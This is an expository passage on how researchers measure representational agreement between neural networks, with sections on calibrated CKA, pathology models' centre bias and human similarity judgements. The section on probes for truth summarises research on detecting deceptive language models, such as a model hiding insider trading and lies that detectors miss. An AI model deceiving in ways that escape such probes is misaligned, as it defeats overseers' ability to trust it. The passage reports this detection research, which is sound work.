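The trend in shared neighbours survives almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, which is fair for the corrected version of CKA. For linear CKA and Procrustes, a correlation of about 0.4 is a weaker trend rather than none. (A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, and says little about how far, so the raw 0.86 is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues reported for CKA.)

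All 204 pairs also scored above chance on the global measures, so the loss of the trend doesn't mean that the models disagree globally. On those measures, though, most of the evidence that better language models agree more with vision models disappeared.

Networks agree about which inputs are neighbours, but the evidence that they agree about how close those neighbours are is much weaker. Gröger and his co-authors used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs. The raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about 0, and most pairs of models did no better than chance. That setting may be so narrow that it counts few pairs of different inputs. With wider settings, agreement was above chance again but didn't keep rising with model scale.

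### Neighbours, links and distances

These results compare neighbours on a small scale with distances on a large one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this confuses two questions: whether agreement depends on scale, and whether it depends on measuring relations or distances. At every scale, networks might agree on relations but disagree on distances.

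To separate the two, they needed a large-scale measure that ignores distances. They linked the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already joined by a path, until all the inputs were connected. The resulting 1,023 links among 1,024 inputs form a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

After the same shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. This is evidence against the idea that only small neighbourhoods converge, but the measure may be less global than it looks. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Across the pairs of models, the scores for links and for shared neighbours also had a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if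 both largely measured the same thing. The researchers note that individual links need not cover long distances.

They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link counted for:

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the two networks' distances for that pair, expressed on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. If one distance is 10% greater than the other, the pair counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

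| Strictness | Score kept, shared neighbours | Score kept, shared links |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter rule lowers any score unless the distances match exactly. The scores that remain at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what one would get if the two networks' distances typically differed by 10% to 17%. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much the distances themselves vary.

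The effect on the trend with model size is better evidence, since lowering every score by the same proportion would not change the order of the models. For shared neighbours, the average rank correlation with language model size fell from 0.91 with no distance requirement to 0.29 under the strictest one, τ = 0.0001. For shared links and vision model size, it fell from 0.89 to −0.17. The same broad pattern appeared when You et al. compared video with text.

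Agreement on relations may be enough for deciding whether two cases are alike. A search engine can return the ten nearest photographs without matching another network's distances. But a system that flags any case beyond a fixed distance from its training examples depends on the distances themselves, so a threshold that works in one network may not work in another.

### Untrained networks agree too

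Shuffling estimates the score two networks would get if their vectors were unrelated. But networks that process the same inputs can have related vectors even before training.

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random parameters. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from the networks' shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

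These CKA scores are not calibrated, and width could account for much of them. Language models of this size usually have vectors with a few thousand coordinates, and random vectors with 3,000 coordinates would score about 0.79 on 800 inputs. But width can't explain the result for shared neighbours, which shows that the untrained models group the problems in similar ways. With k = 5, the untrained models scored 0.592 and the trained ones 0.435, against a chance level of about 0.006.

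Untrained networks probably group problems by the text itself. A network with random parameters still tends to give similar vectors to inputs that share many words, so two such networks can agree on which problems are similar without representing what any problem means. Chen and Bonner found something comparable in vision, where untrained networks shared dimensions because of regularities in the images.

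Training could still add shared structure even if it lowers overall agreement. Trained networks may agree less because they have moved away from the wording, and what they still agree on could be more meaningful. The result also depends heavily on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.875 up to that layer, about the same as the untrained models, and 0.274 after it. A raw score is therefore poor evidence of what networks have learned unless researchers compare it with scores from untrained networks at the same layers.

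Usama and Chang also found that models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830), and shared neighbours showed the same pattern. This is some evidence against the idea that networks converge by representing the world accurately, because it shows that models can agree strongly where they fail. The gap was clear for science and truthfulness but negligible for common sense, and it reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed at it must work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

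### Features that go together in the test images

Trained networks can agree well above chance even when they represent different features. Suppose one system represents only the species and another only the background. On test photographs of two huskies on grass and two wolves on snow, both group the huskies together and the wolves together. Their tables of similarities are identical, so RSA gives a correlation of 1.

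On four photographs with every combination of species and background, the species system pairs the two huskies, and the background system pairs the two animals on snow. The correlation between their tables is now −0.5, though only the test photographs have changed. Dujmović and colleagues have raised this problem for RSA, where researchers often want to conclude that a network and a brain use the same features.

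The match between species and background needn't be perfect. Suppose a large collection has equal numbers of each animal, and the background fits the species in 95% of the photographs. The correlation between the two features is then 0.9. The correlation between the tables is the square of that, 0.81, and linear CKA is also 0.81. A researcher would probably call this strong agreement, even though the two systems share no feature.

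Shuffling doesn't help, because it breaks the link between photographs and removes every correlation, including the one between species and background. The threshold would therefore be close to 0, and the calibrated score would stay close to 0.81. Calibration rules out chance as an explanation, but it can't distinguish a shared feature from two features that occur together.

Researchers can partly correct for this by estimating how well the similarity of the raw inputs predicts each table, then comparing the parts it doesn't predict, a method Gröger and his co-authors attribute to Cui and colleagues. This may work for simple properties such as brightness, but it can't separate species from background if the two always vary together in the test photographs. Researchers then have to choose or make photographs in which the two vary independently, and they can do that only for features they have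 thought of.

### The same answers from different representations

Networks can solve the same task perfectly and still represent their inputs differently. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that, in networks made only of linear layers, how a network represents its inputs can be completely independent of what it computes.

The background-heavy and species-heavy networks, for example, differ only in scale, so their last layers can give every photograph the same score, although their CKA is 0.47 and they share no nearest neighbours. When the scores match, no test of the networks' answers can reveal the difference between them, whereas a network that splits huskies into separate types may fail when the background is sand.

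Conversely, two networks could have identical vectors, and so a CKA of 1, but disagree on two of the four photographs because one outputs the species coordinate and the other outputs the background coordinate.

Usama and Chang found signs of such a gap in trained models. A probe trained to predict from one model's vectors whether its answers were correct could also do so for another model, with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, 1.5% of the model's answers changed, and 5.5% changed on a larger set of problems. The shared signal was weak, and the models seemed to make little use of it. Their method could only find signals that a linear probe can read, so the models may share something else that matters more.

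These examples weaken the inference from agreement to common reasoning. They also make agreement more interesting, because if solving the same task doesn't force networks to have the same neighbours, something else must explain why trained networks share so many more neighbours than chance predicts. The explanation could be the structure of the world, common training methods, or accidental features that the networks' data share.

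### Networks with different accidents

Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap in data and tasks as a cause of agreement. Researchers could test how much of the agreement depends on incidental features by training networks on datasets in which different incidental features correlate with the labels, then measuring calibrated agreement between the networks.

The accidental correlations in the two collections have to involve different features. In one collection, snow might go with wolves while the tint of the photographs varied at random. In the other, a blue tint might go with wolves while the background varied at random. The test photographs would combine species, background and tint in every way. Reversing a single correlation, with wolves on snow in one collection and on grass in the other, wouldn't be enough. Networks trained on either collection could learn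 to represent the background, and they would then agree about which photographs look alike, even though they would give opposite labels.

Suppose that each network gives the species a coordinate of size a and its own accident a coordinate of size b. With enough test photographs, the linear CKA between a network from one collection and a network from the other is:

a⁴ / (a⁴ + b⁴)

This comes to 0.06 if the accident is twice the size of the species, and 0.94 if the species is twice the size of the accident. Two networks trained on the same collection score 1 in both cases, so agreement between networks with similar data can't show which case holds. A real experiment would also need shuffled inputs, to find the chance level, and untrained networks, to find how much agreement the photographs produce without learning. Shared neighbours would be worth measuring too, since their trend remained after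 calibration.

One test in the ReSi benchmark could be adapted to show how much agreement remains when networks have learned different shortcuts. Klabunde and colleagues add artificial features to the training data that indicate the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. They train five networks at each level and compare the networks' vectors on test data where the artificial features are random. They use this to check whether a similarity measure can distinguish the groups of networks.

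Artificial features would be only a start, because they may be much easier to learn than the accidental patterns in ordinary photographs. The hardest patterns to test are those that nearly every collection shares, such as the ones created by photographers' habits. Breaking the link between huskies and houses, for example, will require new photographs of huskies in the wild.

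## Which features make two cases neighbours?

Cancer medicine already has slides that break this kind of link. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. Many hospitals treat the same cancers, but their slides differ in colour and sharpness because the hospitals use different stains, procedures and scanners. Researchers can therefore collect slides in which cancer type and hospital vary almost independently, and see which of the two determines a slide's neighbours. For diagnosis, the cancer is the uniting feature, and the look of a hospital's slides is incidental.

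### Same cancer or same centre

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran this test on ten pathology foundation models, networks trained on large collections of tissue images so that others can reuse their vectors. They used slides of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancer from five medical centres, all from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The slides covered 20 of the 25 possible combinations of cancer and centre. For each combination, they picked ten slides at random and cut ten small patches from each, which gave 2,000 patches.

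They then found the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch by cosine similarity and computed a robustness index:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both numbers are totals over all patches, and a neighbour that matches in both respects counts in both.

Random neighbours would score about 1, because two random patches are as likely to show the same cancer as to come from the same centre. Breast and colon cancer each came from five centres, stomach cancer from four, and liver and lung cancer from three each, so the chance that two random patches show the same cancer is (5² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 3²) / 20² = 84/400, or 21%. The five centres supplied five, five, four, three and three of these cancers, so the chance that two patches share a centre is also 21%. A score of 1 could therefore come from a network that ignores both properties or from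 one that represents both equally strongly. In these models, matches in cancer and in centre both became rarer with distance, so the networks represented both.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, which was worse than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84.

The cancer was easier to identify from Phikon-v2's vectors than from Virchow2's, even though Phikon-v2's neighbours depended more on the centre. A logistic regression probe (a simple linear classifier) identified the cancer with 83% accuracy from Phikon-v2's vectors and 78.6% from the shorter of two versions of Virchow2's. It identified the centre with 99.3% and 95.7% accuracy, respectively.

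Models that identified the centre more accurately also tended to identify the cancer type more accurately, and de Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the cancer predictions relied on centre features. Knowing only the centre would not have helped much, since the best guess from it is right 25% of the time, no better than always answering "breast". But the centre can rule out some cancer types, because one of the five centres supplied no liver or lung cancer. The probes may also have recognised individual slides if patches from the same slide were in both the training and the test data, a possibility not excluded in the paper.

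### How neighbours from the same centre cause errors

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a breast cancer patch are two colon cancer patches from its own centre and one breast cancer patch from elsewhere. A nearest-neighbour classifier would misclassify it as colon cancer because stain colour affected the choice of neighbours more than tissue did.

To find out how often this happened, de Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong answer when the classifier got a patch wrong. They considered only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, so by chance a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

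The researchers found that logistic regression also made more mistakes on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of the centre. This suggests that the centre affects both methods, although a trained classifier such as logistic regression might have avoided the problem by giving the centre's features little weight. The evidence is weak, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for either method.

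Training does seem to help. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. One classifier assigned each slide to the class whose average vector was most similar to the slide's own. The other learned which patches and features to give weight to. The learned classifier was more accurate by about 12% on average, and with one model, GPFM, it reached 81% against 62%. The more a model's vectors clustered by hospital, the less accurate both classifiers tended to be. This relationship was slightly stronger for the similarity-based classifier, but eight models are too few to conclude much from that difference.

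Removing all information about the centre from the vectors could also do harm by removing biological information. De Jong and colleagues point out that different centres treat different patients, so the directions that represent the centre probably overlap with those that represent biology.

### Counting only the informative neighbours

The original index is weakened by neighbours that match in both cancer and centre, because they add equally to the top and bottom of the fraction and pull it towards 1. Up to nine of a patch's 50 neighbours can come from its own slide, and these always match in both. Suppose that 30 of the 50 neighbours match in both, 5 only in cancer, 10 only in centre and 5 in neither. The index is then 35/40, or 0.88, which makes cancer and centre look nearly equal, even though twice as many neighbours match only in centre as match only in cancer.

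PathoROB, a later benchmark, counts only those neighbours. Its index, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) states it, is:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from the same class but another centre, and OS is the number from another class but the same centre. In the example, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the centre influences which cases are neighbours more than the class does.

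The benchmark covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose staff helped to build it, reported in June 2026 that none of the 20 models tested was fully robust. Probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated with the amount of training data at 0.692. More data seems to help, but models trained on more data often differ in size and design too.

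An average score can hide large differences between collections. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, but it scores 0.77 on oesophageal cancer and 0.02 on Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals. When a neighbour on Camelyon matched in only one respect, it almost always came from the same hospital.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that most patches contribute nothing to the Camelyon score, because all 11 nearest neighbours used in the benchmark match the patch in both tissue and hospital. Only 10% to 46% of patches contribute, depending on the model, so two models' scores can be based on different sets of patches. The first neighbour that matches in only tissue or only hospital typically ranks about 149th out of 20,400.

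A model can classify tissue almost perfectly by its nearest neighbours even when its vectors depend mainly on the hospital. If the collection has plenty of tumour patches from the same hospital as the tumour patch being classified, those are its nearest neighbours, and the classification is correct. Without those patches, the nearest neighbours may be normal tissue from that hospital.

Grisi and colleagues therefore compare distances for every patch. For a tumour patch, they find the five closest tumour patches from other hospitals and the five closest normal patches from its own hospital. If the tumour patches are 0.3 away on average and the normal patches 0.2, the hospital affects distance more than the tissue does, and the patch gets a negative score. A positive score means that the tissue has the larger effect. Scores lie between −1 and 1.

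On Camelyon, the median score was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology models. CONCH and Hibou-L both classified tissue with about 97% accuracy from their nearest neighbours, but CONCH had a median of 0.20, tied with Virchow2 for the best, while Hibou-L had −0.44. Even Virchow2 scored zero or below on 13% of patches, and Hibou-L did so on 99%. On all three collections that Grisi and colleagues used for these models, every model had a negative average score on its worst tenth of patches. A good overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular patch has good neighbours.

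### The same tissue under another scanner

The most direct way to test whether a scanner affects a representation is to scan the same tissue with different scanners. PLISM, a public dataset, contains neighbouring slices of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Researchers have aligned the 91 resulting images so that locations correspond across all of them.

These images can also serve as training data. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, gives a network a tile (a small square of tissue) under one combination of scanner and stain. The network has to match it to its counterpart among 900 tiles under another combination. All 900 candidates share the second scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner is no help. Apart from some extra weights, the loss for tile i is:

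−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between tile i under the first combination and tile j under the second, and τ is 0.07. If the correct tile has a similarity of 0.9 and the only wrong tile has 0.8, the correct tile gets a probability of about 81% and the loss is 0.21. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity between the two pictures of the same tissue and lowering their similarity to pictures of other tissue.

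A few months earlier, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar improvement in ten models, whose average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The group didn't publish its method in detail, so SPECTRA is useful as a separate result with a public procedure. The table gives the scores of five models that both groups fine-tuned (trained further).

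| Model | Before | After the method of Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Phikon-v2 changed the most visibly. Filiot and colleagues clustered its vectors for the Camelyon patches and measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, on a scale where about 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Before the extra training, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour versus normal tissue. Afterwards they scored 0.01 and 0.67, even though none of these hospitals had supplied slides for the extra training. In the original vectors, patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner had grouped together, so much of the difference between hospitals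 probably came from their scanners.

The extra training did little harm on other tasks. With the July method, average accuracy at predicting gene activity from tissue rose for nine of the ten models, and average performance on a set of whole-slide tasks rose for all ten. Filiot and colleagues suggest that the scanner's signature had acted as noise for classifiers. They describe the PathoROB index as a proxy, since it doesn't measure how accurate a particular diagnosis would remain in a new hospital.

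In SPECTRA's results, scores on one TCGA classification task fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. Each tissue-source code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a network that recognises the source can infer the cancer type. Scores may have fallen because the networks stopped using this shortcut or because they lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, but tests on slides from hospitals outside TCGA might. If the original networks still score higher there, their advantage probably came from biology.

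The SPECTRA researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the PathoROB scores are somewhat inflated. The rise in accuracy on other tasks is better evidence, because the researchers didn't use those tasks to decide when to stop.

### Large in the vector, small in the answer

The feature that most affects which cases are neighbours in a network need not be the one that most affects its answers. Suppose a network gives the background a larger coordinate than the species, as the first toy network did, but its last layer uses only the species. Each case's neighbours then depend on the background, but replacing the snow with grass never changes the answer.

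Trained networks show a similar imbalance. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on biased representations, described earlier, easy features took up more of the vectors than hard ones, even though the networks had learned to output both.

Cosine similarity gives more weight to features that a network can compute easily. In pathology, stain colour is probably easier to compute than the shape and arrangement of cells, which would help to explain why an image's nearest neighbours so often come from the same medical centre. This weighting also means that a low robustness index doesn't prove that a classifier built on the same vectors will fail. But Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher median scores tended to lose less accuracy when the training data contained a shortcut, so in pathology a low index is at least a useful warning.

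### Probes for truth

A language model might represent whether a statement is true, even when its answer is false. Researchers look for this with probes, but a probe trained on labelled statements can learn an incidental feature instead, such as how familiar the true statements sound. Labels are also unavailable for questions that people can't answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to turn each vector into a probability that the answer was right. The loss for one question was:

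[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second part stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few features besides truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that any rule for sorting questions into two groups can satisfy the conditions used to train a probe for truth. For example, a probe could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, the lowest a probe for truth could reach.

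The proof doesn't determine which rule a real probe will find, because a linear probe can use only directions that the model's vectors contain. In experiments, the researchers added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive, and the probe tended to sort the questions by which word was added. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe tended to recover her opinion instead of the review's.

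The results show that logical consistency alone can't identify truth. Alice's opinions are consistent too, and keeping track of what people believe can help a model predict text. The results don't show how often an ordinary probe goes wrong, because the researchers planted the distractions deliberately.

Later work has mostly returned to labels, with better results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on honest and dishonest answers and tested it on quite different situations, such as a model that hides insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. A probe that had learned only the wording of its training examples would be unlikely to transfer so well. The researchers still considered it too unreliable to use as a defence.

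*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they consistently missed some kinds, particularly lies that a reader couldn't detect from the conversation alone. We would expect this if the detectors relied partly on visible signs of dishonesty. Those signs accompany lying in many conversations, but a model can lie without them.

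### "This looks like that"

Some image classifiers explain their answers by pointing to similar cases. The best known, ProtoPNet, comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). It learns a set of prototypes for each class, and each prototype is the vector of a small region in a training photograph, such as the head of a particular species of bird. For a new photograph, the network measures the distance d between each region's vector and each prototype, and scores the match as:

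log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

ε is a very small number, so the score is high when d is close to 0. The network keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the scores, with weights, to choose a class. It can then show the user the matching regions side by side, in effect claiming that this head looks like that one.

The scores determine the answer, which is an advantage over explanations constructed afterwards. But when the network matches two heads, it may have matched their colour, the blur behind them, or something no person can see, while a viewer will assume that it matched them as heads.

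Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make the network match regions that look nothing alike to a person. The faint traces left by JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files, could also mislead it. The explanation correctly identifies which vectors are close, but viewers have to guess how the images are alike and can easily guess wrong.

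One remedy is to identify which features make an image match a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because...* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2021) changes a photograph's hue, contrast, saturation, shape or texture, one at a time, and measures how much its similarity to the prototype falls. If the similarity score drops sharply when the hue changes, the network was relying on colour for the match.

Another approach is to change what counts as similar for the network. PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) trains on two altered versions of the same photograph and rewards the network for assigning the same prototypes to corresponding regions. SPECTRA takes a similar approach to differences between scanners. In both cases, the network learns to ignore only the differences its designers included, so a feature that none of the alterations changes, such as a bird's usual background, can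 still determine which images match.

### Choosing a test

Neighbour counts, probes and interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same network. In the table, the first network represents background more strongly than species but answers by species, while the second represents species more strongly but answers by background.

| | What neighbours share | Can a probe read the species? | Does swapping snow for grass change the answer? |
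|---|---|---|---|
| Strong background, answers by species | Background | Yes | No |
| Strong species, answers by background | Species | Yes | Yes |

Someone who looked only at the neighbours would trust the second network and reject the first. That would be the right choice for an image search or a doctor looking up similar past patients, because the neighbours themselves are the result, but it would be the wrong choice for someone relying on a classifier's answers.

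Neighbour counts also depend on which cases are available. The Camelyon patches seem well grouped as long as each has many others from the same hospital with the same diagnosis, so a count is informative only if some available cases share a patch's hospital or its diagnosis, but not both.

Probes are much less selective. They recovered both the tissue and the hospital with more than 90% accuracy from all 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues studied, so a probe's success hardly distinguishes a robust model from a fragile one. A probe can also find information that the network hardly uses, as Usama and Chang's did. A probe's failure is more informative, because a simple classifier is unlikely to use the hospital as a shortcut if a good probe can't find it in the network's vectors.

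Interventions come closest to the definition of an incidental feature, because they change the circumstances and show what happens. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulates four changes of stain and tests how they affect 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of tumours. Accuracy on the original slides was only weakly related to robustness (correlation −0.28), so a researcher could not have picked the robust classifiers from ordinary test results.

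An intervention is more informative the less it changes besides the feature being tested. Scanning one slice of tissue on two machines changes little besides the scanner. Comparing two stains requires two slices, which contain slightly different cells, so a network trained on PLISM to ignore differences in staining may also learn to ignore some biological differences. Simulated stains avoid this problem but may not look like real ones.

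A network that gave every tile the same vector would be insensitive to the scanner but useless, so the test must also check that the vector changes when the tissue does. Filiot and colleagues did this in one experiment, where they had a network match a piece of tissue to its image from another scanner. The wrong answers included neighbouring pieces that look nearly identical. This shows that the vector preserves fine detail, but not that the detail matters for a diagnosis. Nobody can turn a patient's tumour into healthy tissue and leave the rest of the slide unchanged, so the evidence that a network responds to the disease still has to come from comparing different patients.

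## At what level of abstraction do networks and people judge likeness?

Researchers can use a slide's diagnosis to judge its neighbours. They have no such standard for everyday objects at the higher levels of abstraction, because there are no labels for how alike a dog and a fish are, or for whether a car is more like an aeroplane than a shed. They therefore compare networks with people to see at which levels the two agree.

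### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. If the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat, someone who picks the starfish in effect judges the fox and the cat the most similar pair. Nobody tells the person what kind of likeness to judge by, but the third picture suggests one. If a wolf replaced the starfish, the cat would probably become the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that most people pick the starfish, while most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

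The judgements that researchers use most come from THINGS, a database of pictures of objects. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) report 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. These objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200. But each answer concerns three of the 1.7 million possible pairs, so the average pair appears in about eight answers.

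To fill the gaps, researchers give each object a vector and adjust the vectors until they predict the answers. If s_ij is the inner product of the vectors for objects i and j, the probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is:

P(k) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Suppose the inner product is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0.5 for the cat and the starfish. The formula then predicts that 63% of people will pick the starfish, 23% the cat and 14% the fox.

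Researchers can test a network on the same task by finding the two pictures whose vectors are most similar and counting the third as the network's answer. The network's accuracy is the share of triplets on which its answer matches the human one. Guessing would give 33%.

*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) points out that people's similarity judgements in THINGS reflect both what objects look like and what people know about them. Someone may group a fox with a cat because both have fur or because both are mammals, and the choice doesn't show which.

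### Early comparisons

Peterson and his co-authors compared networks with human similarity ratings and found that the networks missed some of the main divisions that people make. The match improved when they gave each coordinate of the networks' representations a new weight, fitted to the ratings.

*Human alignment of neural network representations*, a 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, extended the comparison to many more networks. A network's training data and objective affected how well it matched people's judgments much more than its size and design, which made little difference. Networks trained on images paired with text, or on large and varied collections, tended to match people's judgments better than those trained only on ImageNet. In the longer preprint of the 2025 paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) cite these findings as their reason for using one basic design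 and varying the data and objective.

### Three kinds of triplet

Randomly chosen triplets nearly always contain three unrelated objects, so they say little about finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore collected a new dataset, Levels, with three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet photographs:

- Coarse triplets show three different categories, such as a husky, a fish and a lorry.
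- Fine triplets show one category three times, such as three huskies.
- Class-boundary triplets show one category twice and another once, such as two huskies and a lorry.

They recruited 508 people online and kept the answers of 473, after excluding those who failed easy checks, often ran out of time or did not finish. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. The instructions let them judge by meaning or by appearance.

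To estimate how well people agree with one another, the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four. The average match was 62% for coarse triplets, 66% for fine ones and 89% at class boundaries. They call these averages the human noise ceiling, but they are the scores of a typical person, and a network can exceed them. Suppose four people pick the starfish and the fifth picks the cat. A network that picks the starfish matches the majority and scores 100% on that triplet, while the five people average 80%.

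The table gives the accuracy of five networks from the preprint before and after the extra training described below. ViT-B and ViT-L are medium and large versions of the same design.

| Network and original training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet with labels | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet with labels | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
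| DINOv1, ImageNet without labels | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2, a larger collection without labels | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| SigLIP, images paired with text | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| Typical person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

Before the extra training, ViT-L agreed with people almost perfectly at class boundaries but did little better than guessing on coarse triplets. Neural collapse would produce this pattern, because it erases similarities between classes. It also erases differences within a class, which fits ViT-L's low score on fine triplets. DINOv1 learned from the same collection without labels and did much better on both kinds of triplet, so the labels probably caused much of ViT-L's poor performance on them.

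According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, networks capture the fine-grained likeness among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but not the coarser likeness that people see between dogs and fish. Their figures only partly fit this description, because most of the networks also fell well short of people on fine triplets. The networks did best at the boundaries between classes, the level that ImageNet's labels define.

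Scores at that level may also be inflated for networks trained on ImageNet, since the test uses ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 scored 92% at class boundaries after training on ImageNet but 64% after training on Ecoset, a collection of about the same size with 565 classes instead of 1000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both images and text, scored 61%, 61% and 90% on the three kinds of triplet, close to a typical person's score on each.

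### Passing on human judgements

The obvious way to correct a network is to train it on the THINGS answers, but these cover only 1,854 photographs. When the researchers tried it, the networks overfitted to those photographs and usually became worse at recognising new categories. Their alternative, AligNet, has three steps:

1. They start with a large version of SigLIP, the "teacher", and keep its parameters fixed. They learn a matrix W and a vector b that turn each of its vectors x into Wx + b, so that the new vectors predict the THINGS answers. A penalty discourages W from rearranging each picture's neighbours.
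2. They apply the teacher to ImageNet and sort the photographs into 500 clusters. They then draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the probability that the teacher gives to each answer.
3. They train other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The adjustment in the first step raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%, where a typical person scores 67%. It also accounted for how divided people were likely to be on each triplet. Otherwise, a triplet on which people split evenly would count the same as one on which everyone agrees.

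In the third step, the loss for one triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

Σ p log(p / q)

If the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.18. It falls to 0 only when all three probabilities match, so the student learns which answers are close in probability as well as which one is most likely.

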